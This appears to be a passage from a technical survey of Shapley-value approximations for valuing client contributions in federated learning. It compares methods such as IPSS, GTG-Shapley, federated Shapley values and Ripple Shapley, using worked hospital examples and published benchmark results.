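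$$\sum_{i\in N}\hat\phi_i=\bar U_K-U(\emptyset)$$

where $\bar U_K$ is the average utility of all coalitions of exactly K clients. An error below 1% therefore means that, if the ten clients had similar scores, a model trained by just two of them achieved about 99% of the full gain. Two clients' data were nearly enough for the task, which is not the situation in which hospitals most need a federation.

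The formal error bound applies under similar conditions. It assumes a linear regression in which n clients each hold t records from one distribution, with the negative mean squared error as the utility. The relative error is at most of the order of (n − k*)/(k*nt). For the MNIST digits, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels split among ten clients, the full expression gives about 0.02% even if the server trains only single-client coalitions (k* = 1). But the bound requires k*t to be larger than the number of features, so the small coalitions must have enough data to fit the model alone. It also compares expected values, which are the same for every client under these assumptions. Dividing the gain equally would therefore be correct in expectation, so the bound is no evidence that IPSS can tell good clients from bad ones.

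### Marginal or complementary contributions?

IPSS uses marginal contributions because Wei and colleagues argue that these vary less than complementary contributions. A complementary contribution is the difference between a coalition's utility and the utility of all the clients outside it. In their proof, they again assume linear regression and identically distributed data, and they define utility as the sum of errors on the coalition's own training records. Adding client i to a coalition then changes the sum only by the errors on i's records, because the other errors cancel. A complementary contribution includes the errors on every client's records. With ten equal clients split into two groups of five, its variance is fifty times that of a marginal contribution.

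In a real federation the cancellation is only approximate, because the server scores every model on the same test set and models trained on different data do not make identical errors. The proof also covers noise in the data, not the randomness in which coalitions the server draws. In the three-hospital example, the two kinds of contribution vary equally within each coalition size. For each kind, two of the three clients have a standard deviation of 0.10 at the middle size, and all other standard deviations are zero.

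Wei and colleagues measured the variance directly, running both schemes 100 times on FEMNIST with three to ten clients, and found it lower for marginal contributions. One likely reason is that their sampling framework counts a coalition size as zero when the server has no usable pair of coalitions for it. Marginal contributions in large coalitions are close to zero anyway, but complementary contributions range from −0.40 to 0.86 in the example, so a missing size causes a much larger error.

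### The credit that disappears

IPSS treats gaps the same way. It counts coalitions larger than k* + 1 as zero. Unsampled coalitions of size k* + 1 also count as zero, because the formula divides by the number of coalitions that exist rather than the number sampled. The scores still satisfy the null player axiom, since a useless client gets zero, but they violate the efficiency axiom.

Wei and colleagues give an example with four clients and ten evaluations, in which the server trains every single client and five of the six pairs. The scores are 0.22, 0.20, 0.184 and 0.167, which add up to 0.77, although the clients' total gain is 0.85. Client 1 should get 0.26. The omitted pair is {2, 3}, so clients 2 and 3 each appear in two pairs, while clients 1 and 4 each appear in three. The algorithm requires all clients to appear equally often, so the server would have had to stop at four pairs.

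For the three hospitals, leaving out the full coalition gives values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.27, which total 0.77 instead of 0.86. Each client's value falls by a third of its leave-one-out score. Client 3, whose departure would hurt the joint model most, loses 0.053 and the others lose 0.02 each, so clients 2 and 3 are no longer tied. If the hospitals divide revenue from the buyer who pays €100,000 only for an accuracy of at least 0.85, only client 3's share falls, from €66,700 to €33,300. Clients 1 and 2 still get €16,700 each.

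In the extreme case, the utility is 1 if all n clients take part and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each client's Shapley value is 1/n. Every coalition that IPSS trains has utility 0, so it gives every client zero, and a larger budget doesn't help unless it is large enough to include the full coalition.

The method also degrades as federations grow. With 100 clients, Wei and colleagues set the budget to n log n, a few hundred evaluations. This covers each client alone but at most about a tenth of the 4,950 pairs, and the rest count as zero. A client's score is then little more than its gain when alone, divided by 100. Wei and colleagues could not compute exact values at that scale, so they checked whether clients with no data got zero and clients with identical data got equal scores. Gain when alone would pass both tests, so passing them is weak evidence of accuracy.

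### When real data come close to the bad case

Federated data come close to the all-or-nothing case when each client holds classes that nobody else has. Suppose ten clients hold one digit each, and a model recognises exactly the digits it was trained on. A model trained on one client always answers with that client's digit and scores 0.10, no better than the untrained model. Each further client adds 0.10 until the full coalition scores 1.00. Each client's Shapley value is 0.09, but IPSS with 32 evaluations estimates it at about 0.004.

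Scaling the scores up to the right total would fix this case because all ten clients are alike, but it wouldn't fix a mixture. Suppose the clients are the nine hospitals that treat the same common diseases and the specialist that always adds 0.01, the untrained model scores 0.10, and the server keeps every coalition of up to two clients. The nine hospitals then keep 88% of their credit, while the specialist keeps 20% because its contribution is the same at every coalition size and the server counts only two of the ten sizes.

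Wei and colleagues also tested clients with different distributions, and IPSS again had the lowest error. But they gave certain clients most of the examples of certain labels, not all of them. A client with mostly sevens and some of every other digit can still train a passable model for all ten digits, so the test doesn't cover the bad case, where only certain clients have any examples of a label.

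The identity above provides a check that costs nothing, because the federation trains the full model anyway. The server compares that model's utility with the average for the largest size it has covered completely. The missing share of the credit is

$$\frac{U(N)-\bar U_K}{U(N)-U(\emptyset)}$$

This is 11% for the three hospitals when K = 2, and 89% for the ten clients with one digit each. A small figure is necessary but not sufficient. In the specialist example it is only 13%, although the specialist has lost 80% of its credit. Training the ten models that each leave out one client would reveal the problem, because the specialist still adds 0.01 when it joins last, while the other nine add nothing.

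The server can also use a formula that preserves the total even when it skips some coalition sizes. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* uses a form of the Shapley value that weights coalitions' utilities directly, in which the empty and full coalitions contribute a fixed (U(N) − U(∅))/n to every client. Each size in between adds 1/n times the average utility of coalitions with the client minus the average utility of those without it. These adjustments cancel across the clients, so the scores add up to the total gain whichever middle sizes the server drops. With only the three single-client models and the full one, the hospitals would get 0.24, 0.34 and 0.29, compared with 0.13, 0.20 and 0.17 if the server kept only the marginal contributions of clients joining first. In the all-or-nothing case, everyone gets 1/n. However, dropping sizes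 means the null player axiom is no longer guaranteed, because a hospital with worthless records starts with an equal share and loses all of it only if the server has covered enough sizes.

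## Can coalition models be rebuilt from client updates instead of retrained?

Most of the methods described so far train a new model for every coalition they evaluate. The server can avoid this training by approximating each coalition's model from the updates that clients already send. It averages the updates from the clients in the coalition, adds the average to the shared model and tests the result.

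### Averaging a subset of the updates

If a round starts from the shared model M, the rebuilt model of coalition S is

$$M_S = M + \sum_{i\in S}\frac{|D_i|}{|D_S|}\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is client i's update, $|D_i|$ is its number of examples and $|D_S|$ is the number the whole coalition holds. Liu and colleagues use this formula in GTG-Shapley. It is the ordinary federated averaging step with the other clients left out, and the weights of the remaining clients grow so that they still add up to one.

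In the earlier averaging example, three hospitals with 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records change a parameter of 2.0 by +0.4, −0.2 and +1.0. For hospitals 1 and 3, the weights are 5/7 and 2/7, so the rebuilt parameter is 2.57. For hospitals 1 and 2 it is 2.18, and for hospitals 2 and 3 it is 2.28. The server repeats this for every parameter and scores each rebuilt model on the test set. The hospitals do no extra work and send no extra data.

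The shortcut requires a model whose parameters can be averaged one by one. Collections of decision trees, such as XGBoost models, can't be averaged this way because two clients' trees may split on different variables at different points and have no matching parameters. A federation that trains trees still has to retrain coalition models, as Wei and colleagues did when they timed XGBoost on census records. The server also has to see each client's own update, which secure aggregation prevents. Under secure aggregation, the server can test only a few coalition models in each round, according to *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026).

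### Scoring once at the end or after every round

Song, Tong and Wei (2019), in *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning*, proposed two ways to use rebuilt models. After training, their one-round method rebuilds each coalition's final model by starting from the initial model and applying all the updates the coalition's members sent during training. It then computes the Shapley value once. Their multi-round method rebuilds the coalition models in every round from that round's shared model, computes Shapley values from them, and adds up each client's values across rounds.

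The one-round method requires only 2ⁿ tests for n clients, but its models can be far from those that retraining would produce. A one-parameter model shows why. Two clients hold equally many records. Client 1's data fit best when the parameter is 10, and client 2's when it is 0. Local training moves the parameter halfway towards the client's own best value. The parameter starts at 0, so in the first round client 1 returns 5, client 2 returns 0, and the average is 2.5. Over later rounds, the shared parameter approaches 5.

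Client 1 would reach 10 if it trained alone. During joint training, client 2 keeps pulling the shared parameter back, so client 1 raises it by at least 2.5 in every round. After ten rounds, client 1's updates add up to about 30, and the one-round method uses that sum as its solo model. The method puts client 2's solo model at about −20, though client 2 would have stayed at 0 alone. Both errors grow with every further round.

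These errors matter only if they change the scores. If half the test cases resemble client 1's data and half resemble client 2's, the errors cancel and the scores are about right. If all the test cases resemble client 1's data and the loss is the squared distance from 10, the one-round method scores the clients about 288 and −213, while retraining gives 87.5 and −12.5. Liu and colleagues tried a version of their method that accumulates updates and scores clients once at the end. It ran two to three times as fast as scoring in every round but was the least accurate of their four variants in all five data settings.

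The multi-round method avoids this build-up because it returns to the real shared model in every round. In the example, client 1's rebuilt model never goes beyond 7.5. But the method needs more tests. With m clients in each of T rounds, the server runs T·2ᵐ tests, or 102,400 for ten clients and 100 rounds. If each test takes a tenth of a second, that is under three hours for ten clients and about four months for twenty.

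*Efficient and Fair Data Valuation for Horizontal Federated Learning* (Wei, Tong and colleagues, 2020) proposes three methods that also build the coalition models from the updates of one training run. One of them, which Liu and colleagues call truncated multi-round, uses a decay factor to give earlier rounds more weight and skips every round whose factor has fallen below a threshold. If the factor shrinks by 10% per round and the threshold is 0.1, the server tests coalitions in only about the first 22 rounds of a 100-round run. But the scores no longer add up to the total gain, and a hospital that joins in round 30 gets no credit.

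### The federated Shapley value

The federated Shapley value of Wang and colleagues uses the same round-by-round calculation but allows for a server that selects only some clients in each round. Let $I_t$ be the clients selected in round t, and let $U_t(S)$ be the utility of the model that results when only the updates of S change that round's shared model. A selected client's score for the round is

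$$s_t(i)=\frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{S\subseteq I_t\setminus\{i\}}\frac{U_t(S\cup\{i\})-U_t(S)}{\binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}}$$

Clients outside $I_t$ get zero for the round, and a client's final score is the sum of its scores over all rounds.

Efficiency holds within each round:

$$\sum_{i\in I_t}s_t(i)=U_t(I_t)-U_t(\emptyset)$$

The right-hand side is the change in utility from that round. Each round starts where the last one ended, so the scores of all rounds add up to the utility of the final model minus that of the initial one. If the hospitals' accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.96, their scores still sum to exactly 0.86. Symmetry and the null player axiom also hold, but only within each round. Two clients get equal scores in a round if both take part and their updates are interchangeable.

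Wang and colleagues presented this as a replacement for the ordinary Shapley value, not an approximation of it. The ordinary value ignores the order in which data enter training. They consider that order important partly because training steps usually get smaller towards the end, so data that arrive late have less influence.

Under this rule, a client's credit depends on when the server selects it. Suppose hospitals A and B hold identical data, and the server selects only A in the first round and only B in the second. If accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.70 and then to 0.80, A receives 0.60 in credit and B receives 0.10.

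### GTG-Shapley, step by step

When coalition models are rebuilt instead of retrained, nearly all the time goes into testing them. Testing took about 98.5% of the time when Liu and colleagues ran the multi-round method with ten clients on the MNIST digits. Their test set had 8,920 images, so testing all 1,024 coalitions in a round takes about nine million classifications.

Their own method, guided truncation gradient Shapley (GTG-Shapley), tests fewer models. In each round, the server does the following:

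1. It tests the shared model from before the round and the one from after it. Call the two scores $v_0$ and $v_N$.
2. If they differ by no more than a threshold $\varepsilon_b$, it gives every client zero for the round and stops there.
3. Otherwise, it draws a joining order. The first few places rotate through the clients in a fixed sequence, and the remaining places are random.
4. It goes through the order as truncated Monte Carlo does, but with rebuilt models instead of retrained ones. Once the current coalition's score is less than $\varepsilon_i$ away from $v_N$, it credits the remaining clients with zero.
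5. It updates each client's average credit and returns to step 3 until the averages settle. In the experiments, this meant that they differed by less than 5%, on average, from their values after each of the previous ten orders.
6. It adds the round's averages to the clients' running totals.

Step 2 assumes that a round with little net gain has little credit to distribute. This is often true late in training, when the model has nearly stopped improving. But if one client raises accuracy by 0.04 and another lowers it by 0.04, the round has no net gain, so the server skips it and the harmful client doesn't get a negative score. Skipping rounds with small gains can also leave a large total uncredited. With a threshold of 0.005, forty rounds that each add 0.004 leave 0.16 of accuracy uncredited.

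The rotation in step 3 gives every client a turn at the front of the order, where marginal contributions are largest. If only the first place rotates among ten clients, each comes first once in every ten orders. The estimate remains unbiased if the server completes whole cycles. If it stops after 25 orders, five clients have come first three times and the other five twice.

Liu and colleagues estimate the number of tests the method needs as

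$$\bar L_b\,\bar L_i\,\frac{2(r-\varepsilon')^2}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon')^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

where $\bar L_b$ is the average number of rounds the server does not skip, $\bar L_i$ is the average number of clients it tests per order, r is the range of the marginal contributions, ε is the error allowed, δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it, and ε′ is the larger of the two thresholds. On an easy task with IID data, the first client in an order may already bring the model close to $v_N$, so $\bar L_i$ is near 1. The number of tests grows without limit as ε approaches ε′, because drawing more orders cannot restore credit that the thresholds cut off.

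With equal shares of the same data for all ten clients, GTG-Shapley ran 7.4 times as fast as the truncated multi-round method.

### Two clients worth 12.5 each can score 37.5 and −12.5

The round-by-round value equals the retraining value if training lasts one round and every client takes part. With more rounds the two can differ greatly, even if the server tests every coalition.

The one-parameter model shows how much Shapley values from rebuilt models can differ from those from retrained models. Suppose half of the test cases resemble each client's data, so the loss is the average of the squared distances from 10 and from 0. The loss is 50 at the starting value of 0 and 25 at 5, where joint training ends up. Client 1 alone would reach 10, where the loss is also 50, and client 2 alone would stay at 0. Neither client reduces the loss alone, but together they reduce it by 25, so their retraining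 values are 12.5 each.

In the first round, client 1's update alone takes the parameter to 5, a gain of 25. Client 2's update is zero, and the average of the two takes the parameter to 2.5, a gain of 18.75. The Shapley values for this round are 21.9 for client 1 and −3.1 for client 2. Over all rounds, client 1's scores add up to 37.5 and client 2's to −12.5, so the total is still 25.

Client 2 is useful because it stops client 1 from taking the model all the way to 10, but the round-by-round calculation gives it little credit for this. The calculation only compares models one round away from the shared model, which client 2 has already helped to hold back, so client 1's rebuilt model never gets near 10. The starting point also affects the result more than it should. The model happened to start at client 2's best value, so early on only client 1 had anything to change.

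The influence of excluded clients remains in real models too. If only client 3 has images of the digit 7, the shared model learns in the early rounds to recognise sevens from client 3's updates. By round 20, the model rebuilt for clients 1 and 2 also recognises them, though a model trained from scratch by those two would not.

A hospital needs the retraining value to know how good the model would have been without it, and the round-by-round value to know how much its updates improved the model during the training that took place. Liu and colleagues judge their method by its distance from the retraining value, so they treat the difference between the two values as an error, while Wang and colleagues treat it as the reason to use their rule. Hospitals that want to pay each other by a rebuilt score have to decide which value they want before they can say whether the score is accurate.

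### Clients the server did not select

Giving unselected clients zero makes their scores depend partly on chance. In an experiment in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, ten clients trained a small network on MNIST for ten rounds, with three clients selected at random in each round. Client 9 had an exact copy of client 0's data. Over 50 repetitions, the federated Shapley values of these two clients differed by more than half of the larger value in 65% of cases.

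The two values are equal on average over many training runs, but a federation normally trains its model once. In each round of this experiment, the server has a 23% chance of selecting client 0 but not its twin, and a 23% chance of the reverse. If every round were worth the same, each twin would expect three rounds' worth of credit over ten rounds, and the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 2.2 rounds. Over 100 rounds, each would expect 30 rounds' worth, and the standard deviation would be 6.8. Longer training evens out their credit less than this calculation implies, because the first few rounds usually bring most of the gain and only a few clients take part in them.

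The proposed remedy fills in the scores that the server could not observe. Picture a table with a row for each round and a column for each coalition, where every entry is the fall in test loss if only that coalition had updated the model in that round. With ten clients and three selected per round, the server can fill in 8 of the 1,024 entries in each row. It estimates the others by giving each round t a short list of numbers $w_t$ and each coalition S a list $h_S$ of the same length, so that

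$$U_t(S)\approx w_t\cdot h_S$$

The method chooses the lists that best fit the known entries, with a penalty that keeps the numbers small, and then computes every client's Shapley value from the completed table. The technique for filling in the table, low-rank matrix completion, comes from recommender systems, which use it to guess how a person would rate films they have not seen.

It can work only if short lists can describe the whole table. That is plausible because clients with similar data produce similar columns and consecutive rounds produce similar rows. For smooth, strongly convex losses, such as that of regularised logistic regression, the paper proves that the list length needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of clients. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, but the tables from two small image models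 were also close to low-rank.

The method needs at least one round in which every client takes part, since otherwise the server would have no information about a client it never selected. For ten clients, that round takes as much communication as four ordinary ones. It is also the only round in which the server can measure coalitions of four or more clients, which make up 848 of the 1,024 columns. For each of these coalitions, the server has to infer what it would have achieved in every other round from a single entry.

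If the completed table is exactly right, clients with identical data get identical scores. In the experiments, such clients' scores were closer together than under the federated Shapley value on all four datasets. The paper leaves out the efficiency axiom as irrelevant to comparing clients, so hospitals would have to rescale the scores before dividing money. In a cross-silo federation, there are gaps to fill only when a hospital misses rounds because it goes offline or joins late.

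### Replacing the test set

Several later methods reduce the cost of testing by changing what they test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SPACE*, compare class averages instead of classifying test images:

1. Each client trains the initial model on its own data and sends the result to the server.
2. The server trains one model to imitate all of these models at once on its validation data, and sends this model back to the clients.
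3. Each client uses it to turn its examples into lists of numbers, averages the lists within each class and sends the averages, called prototypes, to the server.
4. The server combines the prototypes of any coalition, weighting clients by their number of examples, and measures how well they match the prototypes of the validation data.

Scoring a coalition on the MNIST digits then requires comparing ten prototypes with ten others instead of classifying thousands of images. For ten clients, the whole procedure took 160 seconds, compared with 62,473 seconds for GTG-Shapley, and transferred 1.76 megabytes instead of 35.2.

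SPACE also changes the utility. Chen and colleagues object that a client's Shapley value can be lower than the accuracy it reaches alone, as with the three hospitals. They therefore pass the match V′ through a logistic curve,

$$V(S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(V'(S)-\tau)}}$$

which they describe as the share of users satisfied with the model. On MNIST, they set k = 100 and τ = 0.95. A coalition with a match of 0.90 then has a utility of 0.007, and one with 0.97 has a utility of 0.88. This is close to the game in which a buyer pays only for a model above a certain accuracy, so clients that a coalition needs in order to cross the threshold get most of the credit. The method depends on a reliable, correctly labelled validation set, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to obtain in many real settings.

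The FedTSV method, from *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, does not measure accuracy at all. In each round, the server trains the shared model for a few steps on 500 validation images of its own and treats the resulting update as a reference. The utility of a coalition is the closeness of its average update $\Delta_S$ to the reference $\Delta_{val}$:

$$v_t(S)=\left(1+\frac{\lVert\Delta_S-\Delta_{val}\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta_{val}\rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

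The utility is 1/2 with no clients and 1 with a perfect match. The credits of the clients in a round therefore add up to at most 1/2, whether the round raises accuracy by 0.30 or by 0.001, so late rounds can count as much as early ones. Clients that the server did not select still get zero.

FedTSV uses the scores as weights when averaging the clients' models, and sets negative totals to zero. In a simulation with 100 clients, 20 of which had scrambled labels, all 20 ended with a weight of zero, but so did many honest clients with non-IID data. That may be acceptable for protecting the model, but a hospital with unusual patients would object to being paid according to these weights.

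In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the number of players. Their method, HGS-Shapley, uses a random projection to compress each update to about a thousand numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. It then groups clients with similar updates, forming ten groups for 100 clients. To estimate the groups' Shapley values, the server samples 50 orders of the groups, rebuilds the coalition models and tests them on validation data, which takes about 500 tests per round.

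Within a group, the method no longer uses the Shapley value to divide credit. It scores each client by how strongly its update points in the direction that would reduce the validation loss, gives nothing to clients with a score of zero or less, and divides the group's credit among the rest in proportion to an exponential of their scores. With the published settings, if two clients' positive scores differ by 0.25, the higher-scoring client gets 148 times as much credit. Cheng and colleagues want to reward clients with rare and valuable data, but the factor of 148 comes from a setting they chose, not from the clients' marginal contributions.

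### Similarity scores are not Shapley values

Some quick scores don't use coalitions, and a common one is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the average update. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Papers often list this score next to Shapley approximations, but it does not estimate the Shapley value.

For example, three clients of equal size might train a model with two parameters. Clients 1 and 2 hold the same data and both send the update (1, 0), while client 3 sends (0, 1). The average update is (0.67, 0.33), and the clients' cosine similarities to it are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. If learning each parameter is worth 0.5 and a second copy of the same data adds nothing, the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Cosine similarity therefore gives client 3 about half as much credit as either of the others, although its Shapley value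 is twice theirs.

Cheng and colleagues trace the problem to additivity across clients. Scoring each client only by its own alignment treats the utility of two groups together as the sum of their separate utilities, so a redundant client can earn a large reward. In their test with 16 clients, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.355 with the exact Shapley values. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* adds that the average model is an unreliable standard because it may contain malicious or poor updates. In the FedTSV experiments, a score based on cosine similarity gave a malicious client the largest weight.

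### Following an update into later rounds

A round-by-round score counts only an update's effect in its own round, although the update also changes the starting point of every later round. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds this later effect. It scores every training example by a "drop", its immediate effect on the validation loss, and a "ripple", its effect through all later shared models.

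In the one-parameter example, raising the shared parameter by 1 in one round raises it by 0.5 in the next, because both clients move halfway to their own best values wherever they start. After another round the effect is 0.25, and it keeps fading. A real model has many parameters, so a matrix takes the place of the factor 0.5. If an example changed the shared model by $\delta_t$ in round t, its effect on the validation loss L after r rounds is approximately

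$$\nabla L(w_{t+r})^{\top}\left[\prod_{l=1}^{r-1}\big(I-\eta H_{t+l}\big)\right]\delta_t$$

where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clients' combined training loss. The Hessian describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move.

For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so each client sends the server only the 20 directions in which its loss curves most. The server combines these into 50 shared directions, in which it tracks the ripples. Zeng and colleagues found that most ripples had stopped changing after about 20 rounds. Over 100 rounds, training took 481 seconds without the scores and 985 seconds with them, while the federated Shapley value took 48,283 seconds.

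The method needs gradients and second derivatives, so it works only for smooth models, such as neural networks. It requires more from clients than rebuilding does, because they estimate the immediate effects themselves and upload them with the curvature information. A client could misreport both to raise its score.

Ripple Shapley scores also depend on when a client participates. Zeng and colleagues give the example of two clients with identical data, one of which joins early and the other only in the final rounds. The early client scores higher, which they defend by comparing it to the first company to enter a market.

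Like cosine similarity, the immediate effects ignore overlap within a round, because they are added up without comparing coalitions. In the example with three clients and two parameters, each of the duplicates would get as much immediate credit as client 3. Zeng and colleagues tested their scores by using them as averaging weights and measuring the resulting model's robustness to corrupted data. They did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values, because they consider numerical agreement a poor guide to what is useful in training.

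## How accurate are the approximations, and which should one use?

Most people who propose an approximation compare its scores with exact Shapley values, which is feasible with ten clients, but Zeng and colleagues chose not to. Two such comparisons, from 2021 and 2025, gave nearly opposite results for the methods that rebuild coalition models from client updates.

### Measuring the error

Both tests treat the retraining value as the truth by convention. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), a method for federations without a central server, acknowledges that contribution has no universally established ground truth and uses the Shapley value because earlier work did.

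How far an approximation is from the true values depends on the measure used. Suppose a method gives the three hospitals scores of 0.055, 0.08 and 0.08, a quarter of their true values of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32. The Euclidean distance, the length of the vector of errors, is 0.38. The relative error, which is that length divided by the length of the vector of true values, is 0.75. The cosine distance is zero because it depends only on the proportions between the scores, which are correct. If the hospitals divided a fixed sum in proportion to these scores, each would receive the right amount.

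Relative errors also need a baseline for comparison. Giving every client a score of zero has a relative error of exactly 1. Dividing the gain equally has an error of about 0.2 if the standard deviation of the clients' true scores is 20% of their mean, and the error reaches 0.75 only if the standard deviation exceeds the mean. Neither test includes equal division, although any method worth running ought to beat it.

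### Ten clients on handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues divided MNIST images among ten simulated clients in five ways. In one, every client had the same number of images and the same mix of digits. In another, two digits made up 80% of each client's images. The other three gave clients different amounts of data, up to 20% wrong labels, or up to 20% added noise in the images. For each arrangement, they retrained a model for every coalition to get the true values and ran each approximation until its scores settled. They measured how far each approximation was from the true values by cosine distance, Euclidean distance and the largest error for any one client.

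GTG-Shapley was the most accurate method in all five arrangements. Its error was below 0.01 on all three measures except when two digits dominated each client's data. If ten clients share a gain of 0.86 about equally, a Euclidean distance of 0.01 is a relative error of less than 4%. GTG-Shapley was also faster than every earlier method, and in the simplest arrangement it was 7.4 times as fast as truncated multi-round.

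The exception is the arrangement in which the clients differed most, which is also the one most like hospitals with different patients. There, truncated Monte Carlo, which retrains its coalition models, was more accurate than both multi-round methods and nearly as accurate as GTG-Shapley, so rebuilding the models lost its advantage over retraining them.

In these tests, GTG-Shapley came closer to the retraining value than the plain multi-round method did. This is surprising because GTG-Shapley samples from the rebuilt models that the multi-round method tests in full, so without sampling and truncation errors it would give the same scores. Those errors probably cancelled part of the error from rebuilding, but they may not do so on other data.

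### The 2025 comparison

Wei and colleagues compared IPSS, their method that trains mainly small coalitions, with earlier methods on FEMNIST and Adult. They let every sampling method evaluate 5 coalitions for three clients, 8 for six and 32 for ten. Each cell below gives the time in seconds, then the relative error. The model is a convolutional network for FEMNIST and a multi-layer perceptron for Adult.

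| Method | FEMNIST, 3 clients | 6 clients | 10 clients | Adult, 3 clients | 6 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 372 / exact | 2,783 / exact | 40,134 / exact | 164 / exact | 2,820 / exact | 28,983 / exact |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 231 / 0.81 | 352 / 0.91 | 1,220 / 0.83 | 95 / 1.46 | 220 / 2.30 | 732 / 2.19 |
| Group testing | 352 / 0.60 | 484 / 0.70 | 1,612 / 0.87 | 138 / 1.89 | 306 / 2.02 | 1,152 / 1.97 |
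| Complementary contributions | 413 / 0.02 | 667 / 0.40 | 2,553 / 2.60 | 199 / 0.09 | 530 / 0.18 | 1,850 / 0.09 |
| One-round | 7 / 0.46 | 47 / 0.35 | 641 / 0.76 | 13 / 1.00 | 74 / 1.00 | 1,127 / 0.99 |
| Truncated multi-round | 22 / 0.73 | 154 / 0.73 | 2,504 / 0.71 | 48 / 2.93 | 347 / 3.21 | 5,575 / 3.83 |
| GTG-Shapley | 26 / 0.87 | 108 / 0.76 | 680 / 0.75 | 59 / 5.30 | 271 / 3.65 | 1,428 / 3.95 |
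| IPSS | 142 / 0.01 | 211 / 0.02 | 257 / 0.02 | 69 / 0.05 | 146 / 0.13 | 206 / 0.08 |

With ten clients on FEMNIST, IPSS took 257 seconds and had an error of 0.02, while every other approximation had an error above 0.7. Giving every client equal credit would probably have been more accurate than those other approximations, unless the clients' scores were very unequal. Complementary contributions had the largest error of the methods compared on FEMNIST with ten clients, but did almost as well as IPSS on Adult.

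IPSS also had one bad result, an error of 0.49 with a perceptron on FEMNIST and six clients. Its budget of eight evaluations covered the untrained model, each client alone and one other evaluation. The error therefore suggests that a client alone reached only about half of the joint gain. With ten clients the error was back down to 0.02, which is hard to explain because IPSS still bases most of its scores there on what clients achieve alone.

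IPSS was faster partly because one machine simulated all the clients. IPSS trains ten single clients and up to twenty pairs, which takes about 50 client-trainings, while 32 coalitions of average size take about 160. A single machine finishes the 50 much sooner, but real hospitals train at the same time, so a model for two of them takes about as long as a model for ten. Each hospital would still do less work with IPSS, taking part in five runs instead of about sixteen.

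GTG-Shapley took 680 seconds to test rebuilt models, so its running time would hardly change if training the network took an hour. IPSS would then need 30 hours to do its training runs one after another.

### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests include GTG-Shapley, but its error is below 4% in one and 75% in the other. For images, the difference in error measures explains little of this gap. If ten clients share a total value of 0.86 equally, a relative error of 0.75 is a Euclidean distance of about 0.20, twenty times the limit in the 2021 tests.

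The choice of error measure matters more for census records. Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 0.76 by always giving the more common answer, and training raises this to 0.84. Ten equal clients then each have a Shapley value of 0.008, and a Euclidean distance of 0.01 between the estimated and exact values is a relative error of 0.40. Every method that works with differences in accuracy has this problem when the total gain is small.

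Differences between the datasets don't explain the disagreement either. Wei and colleagues also split MNIST in five ways closely modelled on the 2021 arrangements, and IPSS had the lowest error in all five. With noisy images, the error of truncated multi-round was 22 to 34 times that of IPSS, whereas Liu and colleagues had found truncated multi-round only slightly less accurate than GTG-Shapley.

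More of the difference may come from settings, such as GTG-Shapley's thresholds, which discard credit if they are too high. Losing credit pulls all the scores towards zero, which could produce errors of 0.75 to 0.90. It can't produce the errors of 3.65 to 5.30 on Adult, because scores that only shrink towards zero never have a relative error above 1. Scores about five times their true size would give an error of about 4. The number of training rounds may also matter, because the round-by-round value can drift further from the retraining value as training goes on.

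The budget of 32 coalitions put the random-sampling methods at a disadvantage. It covers only three complete joining orders of ten clients, so at least seven clients never join first, where they would usually add the most. In 2021 the same methods ran until they converged. Wei and colleagues varied the budget on FEMNIST and found that the complementary-contributions method needed more than 200 of the 1,024 coalitions to keep its error reliably below 0.01, while IPSS needed fewer than 100.

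Each paper also tested a new method of its own, which performed best. Favouritism is not the obvious explanation for the 2025 results, because Wei and Tong reported poor results for the one-round and truncated multi-round methods, both of which they had helped devise.

The two tests show that rebuilt scores can be close to the retraining value or far from it, and that a federation cannot tell which without retraining some coalitions. They don't establish that 75% is a typical error for GTG-Shapley or 2% for IPSS. The 2% figure depends on data for which one or two clients are nearly enough.

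### Comparisons by other groups

Lin and colleagues, who had no estimator of their own to promote, built a software framework, SVBench, and ran five basic methods on ten clients' models with five datasets. They stopped each method when its scores had changed by less than 5% on average. Owen sampling, which admits each client to a coalition with a varying probability, generally took the least time. It was also usually more accurate than permutation sampling, though permutation sampling was faster on one of the federated datasets.

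The other three methods were group testing, compressive sampling and regression (as in Kernel SHAP). All three have to solve an extra optimisation problem, and Lin and colleagues attribute their slower convergence to this. Compressive sampling also assumes that most players' values lie close to the average. Wei and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they consider that assumption false for cross-silo clients.

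Truncation reduced the number of evaluations in most tasks. Rebuilding models instead of retraining them, and testing only on examples that the models disagree about, made each evaluation much faster but noisier, so the scores could take more evaluations to converge. The benchmark does not include IPSS or complementary contributions, and it measures error by cosine distance, which is unaffected when all the scores are too large or too small by the same factor.

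The FedOwen experiments by KhademSohi and colleagues compare the methods less directly, using only the final model's accuracy. GTG-Shapley did worse than plain permutation sampling in 29 of 30 settings. In the 2021 tests, rotating the clients through the first places of the joining order had made GTG-Shapley more accurate, often by orders of magnitude. But giving each of ten clients a turn at the front takes ten orders, and the server in the FedOwen experiments drew only four.

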